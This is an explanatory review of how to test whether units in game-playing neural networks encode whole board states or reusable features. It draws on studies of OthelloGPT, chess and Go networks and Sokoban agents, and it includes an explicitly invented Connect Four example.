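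One feature in layer 2 is active only when all four corners are occupied and the left, bottom and right edges are full. A decision tree that used facts about single squares would have to check 16 of them, nearly half the board, to confirm this, and the feature might be mistaken for a unit that encodes the whole state. With Zhang's facts about corners and edges, about four checks are enough for an F1 of 0.993. In the game that Zhang traces, the feature is active only at the final step. But it doesn't depend on who owns the discs, so it can't distinguish between the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) ways to colour a full 6×6 board.

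Any real whole-state features would probably be among those that Zhang excluded for having fewer than three active or fewer than three inactive examples. The exclusion removed 285 of the 543 transcoder features in use in layer 0, but only 213 of 3,151 in layer 5. For the autoencoders, it removed a larger share in the last layer (1,048 of 5,156) than in the first (10 of 627). Some of the excluded features contribute to the model's accuracy. Keeping accuracy at about 99.5% took 743 transcoder features in layer 2, at least 96 more than the analysis covered, and Zhang attributes such gaps to features that are rarely active. These features might detect single positions or just uncommon patterns, and nobody has examined them individually.

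### Rebuilding the board from learned features

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked how well learned features match known facts about the board. They trained sparse autoencoders on the sixth layer's output in OthelloGPT and in a chess transformer of the same size. The chess model was trained on the written moves of 16 million human games.

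The first measure, coverage, is the best F1 that any single feature achieves for a fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", averaged over all facts. The second, board reconstruction, allows individual features to have lower recall. It uses 1,000 games to find features that are at least 95% precise for some fact, then predicts the boards of 1,000 other games from whichever of these features are active. The score is the F1 of the predicted board.

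| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The untrained network's low scores show that the features depend on what the model has learned. Without this baseline, some results for other chess concepts would be misleading. The best feature for whether the player still has a queen has an F1 of 0.96 in the trained network but 0.93 in the untrained one, because still having a queen is closely related to how long the game has lasted. Training raises the best F1 from 0.13 to 1.00 for being in check, but only from 0.25 to 0.33 for a pin.

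Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features detect combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. If a white knight stands on f3 in 200 positions and this feature is active in 40 of them, its precision for the knight is perfect but its recall is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. The feature adds little to coverage, but it helps to reconstruct both squares.

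These features lie somewhere between a detector for one piece and a detector for one board, and precision alone doesn't show where. A feature active in only one training position with 20 pieces would be perfectly precise for all 20. As with the probes, success on new games shows that the features can't all be like this, because reconstruction scores of 0.85 and 0.95 require combinations that recur from game to game.

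### From move lists to boards

OthelloGPT and the chess model are transformers trained on move sequences, which limits how far their results apply to convolutional value networks. Much of their early computation reconstructs the board from the moves. One of Zhang's clearest first-layer features is active until someone plays on a certain square, so in effect it detects that the square is empty. AlphaZero can read this directly from its input, so there is little reason to expect as many simple rules in its first layers.

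The meaning of "state" also depends on the network's input. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on an OthelloGPT model trained on championship games. The model can predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another, although both openings lead to the same board. A highly selective unit in such a model might respond to the order of moves rather than to the position. A unit in a convolutional network that receives only the current board can't respond to move order, but one in AlphaZero might to some extent, because its input covers eight time steps.

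The most important difference is the task. Whether an Othello move is legal depends on an exact rule about a few lines of squares, so it makes sense that late neurons respond to those lines. No rule that short determines who is winning in a chess or Go position. Describing late units in a value network will therefore probably take longer decision trees, even if those units detect features shared by many positions.

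The method also works for convolutional networks, and is easier in one respect because all units of a channel share their weights. A researcher can therefore fit a single tree to the whole channel, using facts such as "an enemy stone two points to the left" and "the edge is one point away". Each board then provides one example per point.

### Interactions between stones in a Go value network

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for the patterns of stones behind the value estimates of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. They chose ten stones on a board, five of each colour, and recorded the network's estimate for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of keeping or removing them, with the other stones left in place.

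From these estimates they calculated interactions, which are effects that appear only when several stones are present together. The standard formula for the interaction of a set of stones *S* is

$$
I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),
$$

where *v*(*T*) is White's advantage when only the stones in *T* remain out of the ten. Suppose the advantage is 0 without two particular stones, 0.5 with the first, 0.3 with the second and 1.5 with both. Their interaction is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, the part that neither stone explains alone.

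Zhou and colleagues extended the formula to cover effects that appear when any one of several stones is present. With this version, most strong interactions involved many stones. They note that researchers usually regard such complex patterns as shapes the network has memorised for one specific state. In one example, interactions among three stones carried over to another board, but an interaction among eight stones did not.

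Zhou and colleagues traced the large patterns mainly to a side effect of removing stones, so the patterns are weaker evidence for whole-state encoding than they appear. Real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, so KataGo's training included few boards where one colour has far more. On such boards, its estimate levels off as the leading colour gains stones.

A simple calculation shows how this creates large interactions. Suppose a network's score is the number of white stones, up to a maximum of two. With three white stones, the formula gives 2 − 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 − 0 = −1, which is a three-stone interaction even though the network recognises no shape. The effect grows quickly with the number of stones. For ten white stones and a maximum of five, the ten-stone interaction is −70, fourteen times the highest possible score in magnitude.

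Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a learned typical score for each degree of imbalance between the colours. Interactions among many stones then became much weaker but did not disappear. Some of the remaining interactions may reflect real patterns, since small changes to a Go position can decide the game.

The method can't identify individual units because it uses only the network's final estimate. A whole-state unit for the original board would contribute only to the ten-stone interaction, since removing any stone would switch it off. But a limit on the score also contributes to that interaction, and so can thousands of ordinary units whose effects don't simply add. Applying the formula to one unit's activation would measure that unit separately from the rest of the network. A strong ten-stone interaction would then show that the unit responds to those stones jointly,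 but the unit could still ignore the rest of the board.

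## How to test what a selective unit does

Decision trees, like every method based on recorded activations, describe when a unit fires on the states in a sample, and a different sample can suggest a completely different description. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, randomly chose neurons in BERT, a language model, and collected the ten sentences that most activated each one. One neuron's top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, while its top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked about as meaningful as single neurons.

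*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes such errors partly to looking only at the inputs with the highest activations. But even recording a unit's activation on every input doesn't show which parts of a board make it fire, or whether its firing changes the network's output. Finding out requires experiments on both the board and the network.

### Six tests

A unit that fired on only one sampled state may encode that whole state, detect a rare high-level feature, or be a sampling artefact, meaning an ordinary unit that fired only once because the sample contained few of the states that activate it. These three explanations predict different results in six tests.

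| Test | Whole-state unit | High-level feature | Sampling artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| New states | Fires only if its state recurs | Fires where the feature occurs, which may be nowhere in a small sample | Fires often if the new sample is more varied |
| Near-miss states, with one piece moved | Stops after every change | Stops only if the change removes the feature | Stops if the change affects the few squares it detects, regardless of the effect on play |
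| States that share the concept but look different | Silent | Fires on most | Fires about as often as without the concept |
| Mirrored or rotated states | Silent | Fires, or another unit fires instead | Fires only if its pattern is still there |
| Untrained network of the same shape | Few or no comparable units | Few or no units that pass the concept test | Similar numbers of apparently selective units |
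| Ablation | Output changes only on its own state | Output changes where the feature occurs | Any changes are unrelated to the concept |

### An invented Connect Four unit

The unit in this example and its activations are invented, but the positions are legal. The unit is in the last convolutional layer of a value network. That layer has 64 channels, so it has 64 × 42 = 2,688 units. In a sample of 10,000 positions, each from a different game, the unit fired only on the one below, with an activation of 8.0 against a threshold of 1.

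| Row | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | O | | X | X | | | O |
| 2 | X | | O | O | | | X |
| 1 | O | | X | X | | | O |

The rows above are empty and X is to move. X can play e1, which makes three in a row with both b1 and f1 free. O can block only one of them, so X wins. The unit may detect this double threat, or it may detect only this position.

If a unit does not fire on any of 20,000 positions from new games, the 3/*n* rule implies with 95% confidence that it fires on at most 0.015% of such positions. It is therefore unlikely to detect a common feature, though it could still detect a rare one.

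Near-miss states can be made by moving the top disc of one column to another. Taking a disc from the middle of a column would leave the discs above it floating. This method gives 4 × 6 = 24 positions, all of which can arise in play. In 12 of them, the disc lands on column a, c, d or g, and e1 still wins. In six, an O disc lands on column b, e or f and prevents the double threat. In the other six, an X disc lands on one of those three columns, and X can complete a line of four immediately.

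The unit fires on 11 of the 12 positions where e1 still creates the winning double threat and on none of the other 12. A whole-state unit would fire on none of the 24, while a loose template for the original board that tolerates two wrong squares would fire on all of them.

**The same concept on different boards.** The double threat needs five neighbouring columns, which can be a–e, b–f or c–g, and X's winning move can be in any of the middle three, giving nine versions. We build 50 varied positions for each version. Each position has a control in which an O disc replaces one of X's two discs on the bottom row.

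The unit fires on 141 of the 150 positions with the threat in columns b–f, on 5 of the 300 with the threat elsewhere, and on 3 of the 450 controls. Neighbouring units in the same channel fire when the threat is one column further left or right, as we would expect from their shared weights. The unit therefore detects the double threat, but only in columns b–f.

**Mirrored states.** In the mirror image, X has discs on d1 and e1 and wins with c1. The unit's activation is 7.4, which is consistent with the previous test. If the unit had not activated, the result would have been harder to interpret, because a convolutional network may use separate units for a pattern and its reflection.

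The transformations a test can use depend on the game. Gravity rules out rotation in Connect Four, and chess positions can be rotated only if they have no pawns and no castling rights. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generated 200,000 such chess positions and compared Leela Chess Zero's evaluations of rotated and reflected versions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. Even with search, the evaluations were not fully symmetric, so we can't expect every unit's responses to be.

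In the trained layer, 38 units fire exactly once on the original sample. The average is 31 in five untrained networks with random weights, so firing once does not distinguish a trained unit from an untrained one. But no unit in the untrained networks fires on more than 9 of the 150 positions with the double threat in columns b–f, so the trained unit's response to that threat must come from training.

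This control matters because random networks can contain selective units. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave the image classifier AlexNet random weights and found about 250 units in its last convolutional layer that responded significantly more to faces than to other images. These units also preferred faces in new sets of images. The share of face-selective units rose from 0.008% in the first layer to 0.58% in the fifth, so an increase in selective units with depth is not evidence of learning.

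Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders for language models. Features from random networks often had interpretability scores nearly as high as those from trained networks. For most of their random networks, they kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, since weights can have very different sizes before and after training. The same precaution would make activation thresholds more comparable between trained and random game networks.

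Ablating the unit (setting it to zero) lowers the value estimate for the original position from 0.90 to 0.55. On the other positions where the unit detects the threat, the estimate falls by an average of 0.22. If the unit had encoded only the original position, the other estimates would not have changed.

On ordinary positions the unit's output is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Averaging the effect over all positions would therefore make any rarely active unit look unimportant. This problem arose in research on image classifiers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) then showed that removing one selective unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a single class while barely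 changing overall accuracy.

### Ladders, value and passing in Leela Zero

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* applies several of these tests to the network Leela Zero. The researchers studied ladders, which are chases that fail if a defending stone, called a ladder breaker, stands in their path. They built 50 pairs of boards, each with one board that had a breaker and one that didn't. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

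To find where the network stores this difference, they used activation patching, which copies chosen activations from a run on one board into a run on another. Here they copied activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it, and measured

$$
\text{effect}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}} .
$$

An effect of 0% means the copied activations made no difference, and 100% means they account for the entire difference. Copying channel 118 in the first five residual blocks had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to lowering the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. The patch replaced only 1,805 numbers (5 × 361) out of the about 3.7 million that the 40 blocks output.

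Information can travel only two points per block in each direction, so the distant breaker in the post's example needs at least four blocks to affect the ladder move. The activations in channel 118 differ sharply by then. The network therefore evaluates the ladder almost as early as its filters allow, and a search limited to late layers would have missed the most important channel.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes a near-miss test, in which the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The predicted moves changed completely, but channel 118 looked nearly the same, so it evidently signals something like a stone in the way, whether or not there is a ladder to block. The researchers studied ladders running in one diagonal direction. The other three directions appear to have similar early channels of their own, so a unit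 that doesn't activate on a rotated board may still detect a high-level feature.

The value estimate is stored very differently. Leela Zero's value head has the same design as AlphaGo Zero's. Of the 256 numbers that feed its final layer, six raise the estimate, 49 lower it, and the rest have almost no weight. Tracing the weights back to the board showed that evidence for and against the player lies on two checkerboard patterns, offset by one column. The activation at one of these points can therefore reflect who is winning on the whole board, even if the stones around it are irrelevant.

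The network stores information about passing mainly along the top edge, but the third row from the bottom also contributes. The researchers predicted that many attractive moves in that row would make a pass more likely. To test this without editing any activations, they built an artificial board and compared it with three rotated or reflected versions. Passing was two to three times as likely on the version with the attractive moves in that row as on the others, although all four boards are equivalent in Go.

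A late unit that carries part of the value estimate may respond to changes all over the board, as a whole-state unit would. Near-miss tests should therefore include many changes that leave the evaluation the same. Each of these changes should stop a whole-state unit from firing but barely affect a value unit.

### Steering a Sokoban network

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also tests whether the network uses what probes can read from it. The probes predict what will happen later in the puzzle. If **h** is the list of activations and **p** the probe's weights, the researchers made the smallest edit that raises the probe's output to a chosen level α:

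$$
\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+\frac{\mathbf p}{\lVert\mathbf p\rVert^2}\max(0,\;\alpha-\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf p).
$$

For example, if **p** = (3, 4) and **h** = (1, 0), the output is 3. Raising it to 13 requires adding 10/25 of **p**, which gives **h**′ = (2.2, 1.6). Adding a fixed multiple of **p** instead made the agent act randomly.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that changed behaviour as intended | Best case |
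|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Box to be moved next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Target to be filled next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any alternative worked. This is fairer to the next-box probe because the agent generally didn't push a box where it would obviously get stuck. Even by this measure, edits with the probe hardly influenced the agent, although the probe predicted the next box fairly well.

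In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used similar edits to try to make another Sokoban agent take a longer route than it normally would, and compared them with edits of the same size along random directions. In the third layer, the intended edits worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, while the random ones worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 200 test levels were 25 designs in eight orientations each, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

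Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, used the network's own channels instead of probes. They labelled 59 of its 96 channels as carrying planned routes. One, for example, is active on squares from which a box will later move right. They erased the channels' memory of earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the current observation, which kept the activations closer to those seen in training. Doing this to the 59 route channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Doing it to a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due just to the number of channels.

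These channels affect play in thousands of different puzzles, which a unit that encodes a whole game state could not do. The experiments also changed whole channels or directions, so they don't show how much any single unit matters.

### When other units compensate

An ablation may have no effect because other units carry the same information. Suppose a later unit fires if either of two earlier units does. Removing one of the earlier units changes nothing, but removing both silences the later unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives such redundancy as a reason single-unit ablations are hard to interpret.

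Removing units in groups reveals some of what they do. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained an agent on three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and keeping a pole balanced on a cart. The agent's network had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. The researchers set blocks of neighbouring units to zero, from 5% to 90% of a layer, and measured the reward.

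In the balancing task, the agent generally tolerated losing up to half of its first layer, but much smaller losses in the second layer badly damaged its performance. In the cart swing-up task, removing 5% of the first layer usually made little difference, but the agent failed without units 100–119 or units 270–289. Some ablations improved the reward, possibly because the removed units had been counteracting others.

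Meyes and colleagues conclude that units contribute mainly in combination, and they acknowledge that one agent and three tasks are a narrow basis for this. Their blocks of neighbouring units are also arbitrary, because neighbours in a dense layer may have nothing in common. A better test of a suspected whole-state unit would be to remove it together with the other units that fire on the same state. If the output for that state still doesn't change, the network probably doesn't rely on a stored copy of it.

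Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to learn the unit, because it removes the unit from a network that trained with it (*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, 2020). An alternative is to penalise selectivity during training. Image classifiers trained this way did not need class-selective units, and learning such units sometimes made performance worse. A similar experiment with a value network could penalise units that fire on single positions and measure the change in playing strength.

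### Illegal and unfamiliar boards

Near-miss tests can mislead, especially about whole-state units. A whole-state unit should stop firing after every edit, but a unit may also stop because the edited board is unlike anything from training. For AlphaZero-style networks, an edited position can be legal and still produce an impossible input. If an edit removes a pawn from only the current board, that board no longer matches the seven earlier ones in the input.

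*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* deals with this problem in Leela Chess Zero. The main tests edited only the current position and left the history unchanged. The researchers then repeated these tests with the current position copied into every history slot, and again with a version of the network trained to ignore history. If a unit stops activating in the first setup but not in the other two, it was probably responding to the mismatch between the edited position and the unchanged history.

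The choice of edit also determines what a test can show. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) generated many small changes to chess puzzles and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They then patched activations from the edited board into the run on the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the best move's log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the edited square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

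These edits suit a study of look-ahead because they change which move is best. A test for a whole-state unit needs edits that leave the winning tactic intact, but Jenner and colleagues' filter removes those edits.

Some near-miss states occur in real games and need no editing. Players sometimes reach positions that differ only in whether a rook's pawn has advanced one square, each with a consistent history. If a unit fires on one and not the other, the network's unfamiliarity with the position is a much less likely explanation.
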